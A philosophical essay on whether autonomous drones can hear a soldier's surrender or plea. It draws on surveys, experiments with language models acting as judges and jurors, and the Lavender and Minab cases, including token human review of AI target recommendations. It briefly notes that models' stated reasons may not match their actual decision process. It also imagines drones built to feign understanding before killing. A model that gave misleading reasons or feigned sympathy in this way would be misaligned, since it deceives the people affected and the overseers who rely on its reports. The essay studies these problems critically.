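It is harder to say whether the objection applies to mines. Skerker and colleagues concede that a machine too simple to follow the moral rules of war is only the means by which a person kills, and that their objection does not apply to it. A mine is simpler still, so the objection seems not to apply to mines either. Oddly, a drone that could recognise raised hands and spare the wounded would then wrong every soldier it killed, while a mine, or a crude drone that dived at anything warm, would not wrong them in this way. The crude drone would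 be objectionable for other reasons, chiefly that it would kill people who had surrendered. But an army should not be able to meet an objection about respect by making its weapons less discerning. Skerker and colleagues could instead say that a mine does select its victims, but then they would have to condemn mines too.

The soldier who fires over the wall without looking is also a problem for this view. Skerker and colleagues say that his capacity to act for moral reasons is what matters, whether or not he exercises it. His victims therefore have no complaint on this account, although he gave them no thought. They have a right to have a certain kind of being as their killer, but no right to be considered by him. It is not obvious why a man in a trench should care about a capacity that his killer never uses.

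The account also implies that an army wrongs its enemies by sending sociopaths to fight them, which the authors accept for sociopaths who enjoy killing. Armies have no doubt unknowingly enlisted some sociopaths. If one of them shot a lawful target and followed every rule, few people who later learned of his diagnosis would think he had violated the target's rights.

The argument has a further gap, because Skerker and colleagues apply it only to volunteers and leave conscripts for another occasion. The man near Bakhmut was a conscript, and many of the men who plead with drones may be too. Even volunteers might accept different terms. Since the agreement is imaginary, it depends on what soldiers would have reason to accept, and a soldier who hopes to survive his own surrender might prefer an enemy whose machines detect raised hands to one whose pilots are exhausted. Skerker and colleagues would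 answer that a machine cannot hold the permission, whatever anyone prefers. But the officer could hold it and use the machine to act on it, unless the machine's part in choosing the target breaks the link between them. Sparrow was unsure whether it does.

### Disrespect by convention

Sparrow's fallback argument is that, even if the machine is only a tool, an officer can show contempt for his enemies by his choice of tool. Mutilating a corpse is a war crime although the dead feel nothing, and what counts as mutilation depends partly on custom. Nagel also allows that custom matters, remarking that our culture makes a punch in the mouth an insult as well as an injury. Sparrow believes that most people already see sending a robot to kill human beings as treating them like vermin. If they do, sending one is disrespectful, just as a gesture is rude wherever people take it to be rude.

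Skerker and colleagues object that the weapons people regard as evil in themselves, such as poison gas and napalm, are cruel to their victims, while a missile does the same damage whether a person or a machine fires it. Sparrow's example of the corpse seems a sufficient reply, since cruelty is not what makes mutilating a corpse wrong. His fallback argument also explains why artillery is different, since people have become used to it. He admits that they may get used to robots too, and that his argument would then no longer hold, but he suspects that outrage will grow instead. His case therefore depends on both what people think about autonomous weapons and why they think it.

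### What the surveys found

Sparrow relied on *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* (2013), a YouGov survey of a thousand Americans commissioned by the political scientist Charli Carpenter. Asked about "the trend toward using completely autonomous" robots or robotic weapons in war, 55 per cent were opposed, most of them strongly, while 26 per cent were in favour and 18 per cent were unsure. A campaign for a treaty requiring human involvement in every decision to take a human life was supported by 53 per cent and opposed by 19 per cent. Carpenter wrote on the political science site Good Authority that most opponents of the weapons gave moral or humanitarian reasons.

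Opposition extends beyond the United States. Human Rights Watch (2019) commissioned an Ipsos poll in 26 countries, and about 61 per cent of respondents were opposed. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from analysing satellite images to finding and destroying enemy units without human intervention. That last use had the least support in every country. People who rejected lethal autonomy on principle differed from the rest mainly in how they judged this use.

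The hostility Sparrow describes has thus persisted through several years in which drones became familiar in war, though the survey did not include Ukraine or Russia, where people know drones best. American opinion may have softened, but the two American polls do not measure a trend because Carpenter's used a narrower term than Gallup's "AI-enabled weapons". Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that 48 per cent of Gallup's respondents opposed developing such weapons and 39 per cent supported it, and that opinions changed when respondents were told to suppose that another country was building them.

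Plain survey questions also leave out the alternative to autonomous weapons. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Horowitz gave Americans different scenarios and found that opposition weakened a good deal when the weapons were more effective than the alternatives or protected troops. Carpenter objected in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016) that Horowitz had supplied only facts favourable to the weapons. In his reply, *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), Horowitz accepted that Carpenter had shown widespread opposition, but maintained that it depends on context. Carpenter's objection is fair as far as it goes, since people who hear only of advantages will tend to become more favourable. But people who are convinced that robots treat humans like vermin should be fairly unlikely to change their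 minds on learning that the robots work well.

The most informative experiment is in *Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2023). The researchers told 999 American adults about a United Nations operation against Boko Haram, an insurgent group in Nigeria. A commander has to attack a suspected training camp in a village, using either a drone whose human pilot picks the target or an autonomous drone whose computer program does. With no further information, only 7 per cent preferred the autonomous drone. When the researchers said that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, the odds of choosing the autonomous drone about doubled. When they said that the piloted drone was slightly more likely to do so, the odds rose a further tenfold, which works out at roughly six people in ten. A larger difference in risk had little further effect.

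Much of the hostility therefore seems to come from a belief that machines make more mistakes. A separate sample of 300 people guessed, on average, that the autonomous drone would misidentify its target 55 per cent of the time and the piloted one 37 per cent. The result is probably not limited to Americans. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, ran a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about errors shifted opinion in much the same way in all four countries, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

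These results weaken Sparrow's fallback but do not refute it. A person can think that sending a machine is disrespectful and still choose it to save civilians, much as someone might break a promise to save a life. Even when the machine was clearly safer for civilians, about a third of the Americans chose the human pilot. Some had written that killing "needs to be done by human hands", or that humans have compassion and computers do not. So there is probably a moral aversion that better machines would not remove. But a majority will set it aside for a modest gain in accuracy, and a convention that most people drop so readily is a weak basis for calling a weapon evil in itself.

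Horowitz and Maxey (2026) argue in *Morally opposed?* that how stable these attitudes are depends on moral conviction, and on whether people object to the weapons themselves or to what they expect the weapons to do. Sparrow's argument relies on people who object to the weapons themselves, and none of these surveys shows that they are a majority.

### Doubts about dignity

Heyns and many campaigners express the complaint in terms of dignity. A month after their experiment, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka asked the same people whether even terrorists deserve dignity, whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans, and whether having a machine carry out executions autonomously would violate prisoners' dignity. Those who scored higher on these questions were more likely to prefer the human pilot, but many of them also abandoned that preference when the piloted drone was riskier for civilians.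 In another sample of 1,037 Americans, 41 per cent thought it less ethical for a computer program to kill someone than for a pilot to do it, yet 71 per cent saw no difference in dignity.

Ordinary respondents may not use the word "dignity" as philosophers do. But philosophers do not agree on its meaning either, and critics have long complained that it is too vague to support a ban. If an attacker violates someone's dignity by treating him as a mere object, a gunner who shells a map square seems to do so too. If dignity instead requires that the killer be capable of relenting, Birnbacher's terror bomber has that capacity, but it does his victims no good. Neither account explains what a distant human gives the victim that a machine cannot.

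### Victims who never learn what killed them

Many people killed in war, such as a soldier who dies asleep, never learn what killed them. This seems to count against the whole complaint, since it is hard to see how a man can resent the nature of a killer he knows nothing about. Nagel says the target should be able to recognise a hostile act and see that it is aimed at him. Taken literally, this requirement would rule out most ambushes.

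However, a person can be wronged without finding out. A man whose friend betrays his secrets has a grievance even if he dies believing the friend was loyal, and people don't excuse mutilating a corpse on the ground that the dead man won't know. So if a killer owes his victim recognition, failing to give it wrongs the victim even if he doesn't notice. The sleeping soldier then has the same complaint against the machine as the begging soldier. But he also has it against an artillery crew that didn't know he existed, so the complaint doesn't show that the machine is worse than artillery.

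Having someone to address is different, because only a person who knows he is in danger can feel the lack of it. The sleeping soldier does not lose this, whatever kills him, but the man in the trench does, because he can see the drone and has time to speak to it. Artillery is a poor comparison for his case, because a man shelled from miles away is not left talking to a weapon with nobody behind it. A closer comparison is the Ukrainian operator who made it a rule never to look at faces. That operator could have broken his rule if the man had called out or waved, and this possibility is all that the man in the trench loses when a machine replaces the operator.

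## Whether a machine could listen to a plea

The Ukrainian operator who never looked at faces might still have noticed a man waving. To replace the operator as a listener, a machine would have to receive the man's words or gestures, understand them, treat them as reasons for or against killing him, and be able to change its decision because of them. A good human listener may also care what happens to the man. Current machines can do several of these things, though philosophers disagree about what counts as doing some of them.

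### Receiving and understanding a plea

Whether a machine can recognize a gesture now depends mostly on whether it gets a clear picture. In 2016, Sparrow stressed how hard it was for a machine to tell a person carrying an assault rifle from one carrying a metal tube or a folded umbrella. Current vision models can usually do this at close range. Speech is harder to pick up, because a small drone's rotors are much closer to its microphone than the person pleading is, and many drones have no microphone. A human pilot miles away has the same difficulty hearing speech, and the man in Bakhmut had to plead with his hands.

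If the words do arrive, a language model can translate them, work out what the speaker is claiming and ask a follow-up question. Suppose the forced carrier says that soldiers took him from his village and made him bring food. A current model can tell that he is claiming to be a civilian and that the answer might be different if he had brought ammunition, and it can ask which village he comes from. Some philosophers would not call this understanding. John Searle argued in 1980 that someone who knows no Chinese could give sensible answers in Chinese by following a rule book for manipulating the characters, and that a computer running a program is in the same position. But the carrier first needs the drone to draw the right conclusions from his words, and it might do that even if Searle is right.

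People disagree more about whether a machine can treat what the carrier says as a reason. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) argues that even a system that accurately predicted a good judge's decisions would be relying on correlations between things like patterns of syntax in legal texts. On this view, the carrier's words might change the machine's output without counting as a reason for it.

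Part of this can be tested by observing decisions. If a decider treats a statement as a reason, its decision should change when a relevant fact changes, for example if the food becomes ammunition, but not when an irrelevant one does, such as the man's accent. A machine that failed this test would be a bad listener by any definition, but passing it would not satisfy Ebrahimi Afrouzi, who objects to the way the machine reaches its answer. Several researchers have run roughly this kind of test on machines that play judges and jurors.

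### Machine judges and sympathy

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The experiment varied whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent and how sympathetically the materials portrayed the defendant. The sympathetic portrayal influenced the judges but not GPT-4o, which followed precedent, as students had in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model act more like a human judge, but none worked.

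This looks bad for the begging soldier, who can appeal only to sympathy. However, the experiment varied how likeable the defendant seemed and did not let him plead. It is also debatable whether the judges did better than GPT-4o. An appeal court is supposed to apply the law, and a defendant the judges disliked would have been better off with GPT-4o.

Katz and Zamir (2026) found something similar in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, a larger study with slightly newer models. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The humans balanced legal rules against the justice of the particular case, but the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to do justice. Prompting the models to consider sympathy for a party made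 them only somewhat less rigid.

If drones behaved like this, the begging soldier's chances would depend almost entirely on one line in the drones' instructions. Begging would have no effect on drones told to apply the laws of war, while drones told to do what was just might stop attending to the rules. A human pilot can keep both the rules and justice in mind without being told to, which is an advantage over the models that Katz and Zamir tested, though these are no longer the best available.

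The same rigidity would help the man with his hands up, who wants the drone to apply the rule on surrender every time. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports on an April 2026 lecture in which Eric Posner described a later experiment. Human judges and AI models had to work out which jurisdiction's law governed a dispute. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes, while the models applied the rules consistently and made none. Posner also warned that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its decision. If a drone recorded that a man had shown no intention to surrender, investigators could not assume that this was why it fired.

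### When pleading makes things worse

Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, tested how defendants' pleas affect AI models' decisions. GPT-5.4 generated 500 controversial criminal cases and statements of about 15 sentences in which the defendants justified themselves, expressed remorse or tried to win sympathy. A practising lawyer checked them. Twenty models then played jurors with assigned backgrounds and political views, and made 432,000 decisions on cases with and without the defendant's statement.

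After a plea, 68 to 86 per cent of verdicts stayed the same, depending on the model. Wu compares this with an experiment in which about two-thirds to three-quarters of human jurors kept their first impression. Fifteen of the 20 models gave harsher verdicts on average after a plea. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a milder verdict in 8 per cent of cases and a harsher one in 14 per cent, while Gemini 3 Flash gave a milder one in 15 per cent and a harsher one in 5 per cent. Some of these changes may be chance, since a model can answer the same question differently when asked again.

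Some simulated jurors responded to the defendant's statement. In one case, a woman charged over a murder weapon explained that she had wanted to protect her family from retaliation. A juror played by Gemini 3 Flash found her guilty without this statement and not guilty with it. Other jurors took remorse for a confession. That would endanger the carrier, because his defence starts by admitting that he brought supplies to enemy soldiers.

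However, verdicts softened most consistently when the defendant's background suited the politics Wu had assigned to the juror. In one example, a juror with a small business trusted a defendant because of what they had in common. A drone would not need a political identity, so it need not have this bias. But if engineers try to give a machine human sympathy by having it imitate people, it may also imitate the human preference for people like oneself.

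Machines can also have a different mix of biases from humans. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that language models showed less of a halo effect than people do, so one good impression had less influence on their other judgements. But they showed more of a "virtuous victim" effect, the tendency to think better of someone because others have wronged him. This might help the forced carrier, but it might also help a soldier who invented a similar story.

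A good listener should be open to persuasion without siding with whoever speaks best. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested this with 15 appeals on which real judges had disagreed. Four language models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 models or versions of models decided the cases. Each advocate argued a randomly assigned side, so a judge unaffected by the quality of the arguments would have sided with each advocate about half the time. The stronger advocate typically won 58 to 71 per cent of the time. The strongest advocate beat the weakest from 63 per cent to over 90 per cent of the time, depending on the judge.

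The large commercial models were among the steadier judges, and the stronger advocate won about 60 to 63 per cent of the time before them. Suttle and Lillis point out that a result closer to 50 would not necessarily be better, because a judge that could not tell good arguments from bad would also score about 50. It is also proper for the better advocate to have some influence, since that advocate may have noticed a point the other missed. But a soldier who has rehearsed a lie may argue better than a frightened man with a wounded leg.

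### Feeling that one has had a hearing

Other experiments test whether people consider a hearing before a machine fair. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) told Americans about John Smith, a fictional man who, depending on the scenario, loses a dispute over a smudged camera lens, is denied bail or receives the maximum sentence for manslaughter. Either a human or an algorithm decided his case, and the study described both as highly competent. In some versions John had a hearing. If the decider was an algorithm, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, so that the algorithm could also assess his credibility and emotions.

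People rated the human proceedings as fairer, but a hearing raised their ratings of both the human and the machine proceedings. A machine that held a hearing could seem about as fair as a human who did not. The remaining gap between human and machine ratings had more to do with beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than with whether John had a voice or the judge understood him.

In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two further experiments with 7,651 participants. When a human reviewed an algorithm's recommendation before deciding, the gap closed even if the human hardly scrutinised it. It closed fully among white and conservative participants, but only partly among black liberals. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed process look legitimate. People's sense of fairness is therefore a poor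 guide to whether anybody listened.

### From the courtroom to the trench

A courtroom study leaves out much of what makes listening difficult in war. The models read tidy English text and faced no approaching enemy. A defendant in court is unarmed and under guard, whereas a drone may have only a few seconds of blurred video of a man who could be holding a grenade. John was not about to die, and the people who rated his treatment were onlookers. These results also don't show that machines listen worse than soldiers, because nobody has put the same pleas to drone pilots under fire.

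An autonomous drone may have to carry its model on board because an enemy can jam its radio link, and this favours small models. In the experiment by Suttle and Lillis, the small versions of Claude and Gemini were mostly easier to sway than the large ones.

The greatest difference is that a judge is supposed to be impartial, while the man in the trench pleads with an enemy army that wants to win. His own side may also gain if the machine accepts false pleas.

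### The arithmetic of false surrenders

Suppose 100 soldiers signal surrender to autonomous drones. Of these, 95 are sincere and the other five mean to attack or slip away. An army can set its drones to be trusting or suspicious. On the trusting setting, a drone rejects 2 per cent of sincere surrenders and accepts 80 per cent of false ones. On the suspicious setting, it rejects 20 per cent of sincere surrenders and accepts 20 per cent of false ones. On either setting, it shoots anyone whose surrender it rejects. These numbers and the results in the table are invented.

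| Sincere soldiers among 100 | Setting | Sincere soldiers killed | Ruses believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | Trusting | 1.9 | 4 |
| 95 | Suspicious | 19 | 1 |
| 60 | Trusting | 1.2 | 32 |
| 60 | Suspicious | 12 | 8 |

With 95 sincere soldiers, changing the drone from trusting to suspicious prevents three ruses and kills about 17 more people who were really surrendering. The suspicious drone is right four times out of five about each kind of soldier, but 19 of the 23 people it shoots are sincere, because pretenders are so rare.

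If enemy commanders notice that the drones nearly always believe raised hands, they may order more of their men to pretend, so that only 60 of the next 100 are sincere instead of 95. The trusting drones would then believe 32 ruses. Changing the setting would prevent 24 of them, but the drones would kill about 11 more sincere soldiers. The army would have a much stronger motive to change it than before, and more sincere soldiers would die because their comrades had pretended.

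Machines might make this problem worse, because drones that run the same program tend to make the same mistakes. A trick that worked on one would probably work on the rest until engineers changed the program, whereas pilots differ in what fools them.

If sincere soldiers also hear that the drones shoot one in five people who surrender, some will keep fighting or run instead, and many of these will die. The table leaves out these deaths because the soldiers never signalled, so the suspicious setting leads to more deaths than the table shows. An army can reduce its mistakes by announcing exactly which signals its drones accept, but pretenders will also learn which signals to use.

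A better solution is to ask for something that makes a ruse useless. A soldier who leaves his weapon behind and walks 200 metres into the open has given up most of his ability to attack, so the drone has less need to judge his sincerity. A man with a wounded leg may be unable to do this, so the drone might instead watch until he has thrown his rifle out of reach.

A ruse also does the army much less harm if no infantry are coming to collect the prisoners. It would then be hard to justify a setting that stops four more pretenders than believing everyone would, but kills 19 sincere soldiers.

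The carrier's story is easier to fake than a surrender, since a soldier gives up nothing by saying that someone forced him into the trench. If such stories worked, more soldiers would tell them. The drone could ask for details and check them, but it could also tell the carrier to come out unarmed and wait for troops. He would then be safe for the moment whether or not the drone could confirm his story.

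### A machine with no life to lose

Skerker and colleagues would object to a machine killing anyone even if it overcame all these difficulties. They grant, for the sake of argument, that a future weapon might act just like a morally responsible person. Even without any moral judgement, it might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because many unlawful killings result from mistaking a camera for a gun or reacting too slowly. But Skerker and colleagues hold that the machine would have no life of its own to value. In their view, people learn what a life is worth by facing their own mortality and by caring about projects that take effort and may fail.

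They doubt that a machine could feel anything. This matters because people often understand losses they have never suffered by drawing on ones they have. A judge without children can grasp what it means to lose a child because she has lost other things. A machine that had never felt anything would have no such starting point, but one with feelings and aims of its own might, even if it could not die. Nobody has settled whether current models feel anything. Their ability to write movingly about grief is weak evidence, since they learned it from texts by people who had grieved.

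If the machine feels nothing, it can be compared with a pilot above the trench who is a psychopath and follows every rule because he wants a promotion. Skerker and colleagues make a similar comparison and judge the machine to be worse, because a sociopath at least values his own life, though he cannot extend that concern to others. It is hard to see how this helps the man in the trench. Valuing his own life gives the pilot no reason to spare anyone else's, and if he were on the ground, it would give him a reason to shoot first when in doubt.

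Psychologists disagree about whether psychopaths fail to distinguish moral rules from other rules, or recognize moral rules but don't feel bound by them. On Skerker and colleagues' account, the answer could determine whether the pilot had permission to kill the begging soldier, even though he did exactly what a normal pilot would have done.

A machine might recognise surrender more reliably than the best pilot, ask the carrier to explain himself and leave alone soldiers whose deaths would serve no purpose. Even if it spared more people than any human would, Skerker and colleagues would say that it wronged every soldier it killed. But their argument, even if sound, gives no reason to stop a machine from holding fire, because nobody needs permission to spare a life.

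Any pilot would have killed the soldiers this machine kills, as well as others it spares, so all of these soldiers have good reason to prefer the machine. It may still wrong those it kills, but the soldiers' preference suggests that a killer's ability to value life matters to his targets mainly because it might lead him to spare them.

### Being understood and getting the right answer

The surrendering soldier needs only the right answer, even if a program reaches it by matching the position of his arms to a stored pattern. A pilot who understood his despair but mistook his gesture for a threat would not help him. The carrier needs the drone to follow his story, since it can hardly answer him correctly otherwise, but he does not need it to feel anything. This fits Chen and colleagues' 2022 finding that people cared more about whether the decider was accurate and thorough than about whether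 it understood John.

No answer to the begging soldier is correct in the same way, at least if killing him would help the other side. If the machine spares him, he has little reason to mind that it did not care about him. If it refuses, he dies, as he would have if a pilot had refused. But the pilot might have known what the soldier was asking for and found it hard to live with refusing, while a death caused by the machine may not trouble anyone. Skerker and colleagues mention this capacity to suffer over taking a life, and say that someone who has it may need a quiet moment afterwards.

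People probably differ in how much this would matter to them. One of the three philosophers who wrote the paper admits to not sharing the common feeling that it would be worse to be killed by a robot than by a terrorist.

The soldier needs more than to feel understood. Chen and colleagues describe research in which people treated computers much as they treat each other, for instance by judging a computer more gently when that same computer asked for their opinion. The soldier might therefore feel understood by a drone that answered him in a kind voice. Suppose an army built its drones to tell every man who begged that they understood and were sorry, and then to shoot him. Some of the men might die less frightened, yet most people would find the practice grotesque. One explanation is that the men had reason to want somebody to understand them, and the practice would deceive them about whether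 anybody did.

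## Referring the decision to a human

Referral falls between a human pilot and a machine that decides alone. The machine finds the target, holds its fire, sends pictures and sound to a human and waits for a decision. A drone that told a begging man it understood him might be deceiving him, but it could truthfully tell him that it had called a person who might understand.

### What sets off a referral

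An army could have its machines refer every case to a human, including those of the surrendering soldier, the begging soldier and the forced carrier. A human would then decide each case, as with a remotely operated weapon. How much this helped them would depend on what the machine sent. A reviewer with live video and sound can judge the case almost as a remote pilot would, but one with only a still picture labelled "armed soldier" can do little except trust the label.

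An army could instead have its machines refer only the cases they classify with low confidence, which needs far fewer reviewers. This would help the carrier if his story made his classification uncertain. It would not help the begging soldier, because the machine correctly classifies him as an enemy soldier with high confidence.

A machine could also refer a case whenever the person it is targeting asks. Only this arrangement resembles an appeal, because the person asks a second decider to review the machine's decision. He needs a way to ask, such as a microphone or an agreed gesture, and he has to know that he can, perhaps from a message played through the drone's loudspeaker. The reviewer must be able to see and hear him, and must have the authority to spare him even if he is a lawful target.

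Nearly everyone who noticed the drone would ask for a human to decide, because they would lose nothing by asking and the delay could give a soldier time to crawl into a dugout. An army could reasonably limit this delay to people who keep their hands in view and move away from their weapons. The begging soldier could do that without offering to surrender.

Referring the decision to a human protects the man in the trench only if the machine holds fire until it gets an answer. Asaro describes two arrangements that the American military has discussed. With a "human in the loop", the weapon cannot fire until a person decides. With a "human on the loop", a person supervises one or more machines that do much of the work themselves, and may be able to stop them. If the machine fires unless the supervisor objects, the man can die because the supervisor was looking at another screen.

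### Asaro's conditions for a review

Asaro would require the machine to refer every case to a human, however good it is. If software could tell soldiers from civilians better than anyone, he would have it advise the person who decides. He adds that remote operation already takes soldiers out of danger, so an army can spare them much of the fear that causes mistakes without automating the decision.

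Asaro requires that the human reviewer have time, training and information, and be accountable for the decision. Accountability partly depends on the other three, because people are less inclined to hold someone responsible for a choice made in a rush or without the facts. Asaro concludes that it is irresponsible to design a system that puts reviewers in this position.

An army that rushes its human reviewers can't justify full autonomy by pointing out that they do no better than a machine. It has shown only that it can make people decide badly. Asaro makes the same point when he refuses to lower the standard just because people under pressure fall below it.

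His conditions do not expressly require anyone to hear the target. In the carrier's case, however, adequate information must include the carrier's own account, because nobody else within reach knows how he came to be in the trench.

### Sparrow's objections to calling home

In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow considers two proposals for human oversight. Arkin suggested that an operator could monitor a robot's ethical reasoning and step in before it did something wrong. Others, including Leveringhaus, suggested that a robot could contact an operator whenever its program could not resolve a case. Sparrow's first objection is that the need to "phone home" gives up much of the reason for building autonomous weapons, which is that they can decide faster than people and work where radio links fail. He grants that some advantages would remain, since one operator could oversee several robots and limited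 radio capacity would serve more of them.

The delay from referring a decision to a human matters most in fights that are too fast for anyone to plead, such as those between two fighter aircraft or between a ship and an incoming missile. These fights leave no time for a referral. But a drone above a man with a wounded leg can usually wait a few minutes for a human to decide.

A more serious problem is that the drone must depend on radio. Jamming is one of the main reasons armies want drones that can finish an attack without a pilot. If a drone holds fire whenever it cannot reach a reviewer, the enemy can disarm it by jamming the link. If it fires anyway, a soldier may lose his chance to be heard because his own side is jamming the link. An army could vary the rule, letting a drone that has lost contact attack a moving tank but not a man lying alone. Some drones in Ukraine trail a thin optical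 fibre back to the pilot, which radio jamming does not affect, though it limits their range.

Sparrow's other, more philosophical objection is that recognising an ethically difficult case takes reasoning as complex as resolving it. So if we cannot trust a machine to decide hard cases, we cannot trust it to recognise them either.

People often know when they can't settle a question. A family doctor who can't diagnose a rash may still know that it needs a specialist. Machines can do something similar. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that large language models could often predict which questions they would answer correctly, though their predictions became less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of task. Engineers can also give the same video to several models and refer the case to a human if the models disagree. Disagreement is a sign that the case is difficult,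 even if none of the models can identify which of them is right.

The test for referral can also be cruder than the test for killing, because referring an easy case by mistake wastes a reviewer's time, whereas mistaking a civilian for a soldier may kill the civilian. An army can therefore set its machines to refer many more cases than need it, as a doctor refers many patients who turn out to be healthy.

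Sparrow is right, however, about the machine that is wrong and confident. If a drone classifies the carrier's sack of bread as ammunition with full confidence, it will not refer the decision to a human, and several models trained on similar pictures may all make the same mistake. Referral also depends on the drone being able to pick out the facts that matter. If it has not been trained to distinguish bringing food from bringing ammunition, it will not flag the case as uncertain.

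Referral on request avoids much of the difficulty of getting a drone to identify hard cases. The carrier himself tells it that his case is hard, so it only has to recognise that he is asking for a human, which is far easier than judging whether he is right. If he is unconscious or asleep, he cannot ask, and referral still depends on the drone detecting its own uncertainty.

### Twenty seconds for a life

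In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call on software called Lavender. According to six Israeli intelligence officers, it rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 of them as suspected militants. The officers said the army approved its use after checking a sample and finding it right about 90 per cent of the time. One said that he had "zero added-value as a human" and spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was male.

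At the sample's error rate, the whole list would have contained about 3,700 people whom the software had wrongly marked. A reviewer who checks only the target's sex cannot catch the error when the target is a man. Nothing he could read in 20 seconds would tell him, for example, that the target shared a militant's name or was using a phone that a militant had given away.

The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described the software as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law. The two accounts conflict about what the software does, but they conflict less than they seem to about the checks, because an army can require careful verification while its officers, under pressure to produce targets, spend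 20 seconds on it. Outsiders have not been able to examine how the officers worked.

People ordered every strike, so Lavender was not an autonomous weapon. But according to the officers, the human decision added so little that removing it would hardly have changed who died. The people on Lavender's list had no way to contest their place on it, and the journalists who sued the American government found themselves in the same position.

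### How many cases one reviewer can hear

A reviewer can get through 180 cases an hour at 20 seconds each, or 12 at five minutes each. Suppose an army has 100 drones in the air and each refers three cases an hour, making 300 in total. The drone and referral figures are invented, and the table assumes that reviewers never pause. The middle row uses the rate of the American officers who approve up to 80 targets an hour. The last column assumes that 12 people ask for a human at the same moment and only one reviewer is free.

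| Time for each case | Cases per reviewer in an hour | Reviewers needed for 300 cases an hour | Wait before the last of 12 people is heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 180 | 2 | 3 minutes 40 seconds |
| 45 seconds | 80 | 4 | 8 minutes 15 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 12 | 25 | 55 minutes |

The carrier could hardly tell his story in twenty seconds, and the reviewer would also need a translation and perhaps an answer to a question. Five minutes would be enough, but the last man in the queue would then wait almost an hour, longer than many small drones can stay in the air. Another drone would have to take over, or the army would have to let him go.

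Giving each case five minutes would take 25 reviewers, still far fewer than the 100 pilots the same drones would need if a human flew each one. An army that gives its reviewers 20 seconds is choosing to use 23 fewer reviewers, not responding to a shortage of people.

It could also reduce the work by setting its machines to refer fewer cases. If they referred only one in ten of the same cases, 30 an hour, three reviewers could give each case five minutes. Everyone who reached a reviewer would get a proper review, and an inspector who watched only the reviewers would think the system worked well. The inspector would have to check the 270 cases the machines decided alone to find out whether those decisions were correct.

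### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern city of Minab. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died, while Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, according to SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry's findings in late November. Most of what is known comes from officials who have talked to journalists.

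The school stood beside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and had once been part of that compound. By 2016, satellite pictures showed a fence between them and a separate entrance to the school. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Officials later reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the database.

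The system also carried warnings that some target records were out of date and needed checking. According to SAN, sources told CNN that senior commanders approved strikes despite these warnings, and two of them gave "expediency" as the reason. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that analysts had updated the records of mobile and more threatening targets first, which left fixed sites such as this one largely unverified.

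AI's role is disputed. American forces were using Maven to process intelligence and prioritise targets, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic's model Claude, which was built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target, but says the retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* stresses that nothing published so far shows that software decided on its own to attack a school.

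Some former officials blame people instead. They told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that the compound had probably been on an American target list that people had compiled over decades. They thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a program could have compared old and new satellite pictures or easily found the school online. These accounts are compatible, since software may have recommended the target because people had failed to correct a record that described it as military, and a person may then have approved it.

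Several people therefore had a chance to stop the strike, and the review still failed. Albergotti reports that human reviewers usually look at such targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. But reviewers who see only the latest picture and an old label have little reason to doubt the label, and more time alone would not have given them the information that Asaro requires. A separate process for vetting the intelligence behind a target is optional, and according to The Decoder, it is unclear whether anyone used it.

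The warnings about old records count against Sparrow's view that noticing a hard case takes as much judgement as resolving it. A computer can check the date on a record without any understanding of what a school is. In this case, people who could have acted on the warnings received them and went ahead anyway. A system that refers doubtful cases to humans must therefore also oblige somebody to look into the doubt before the attack can go on.

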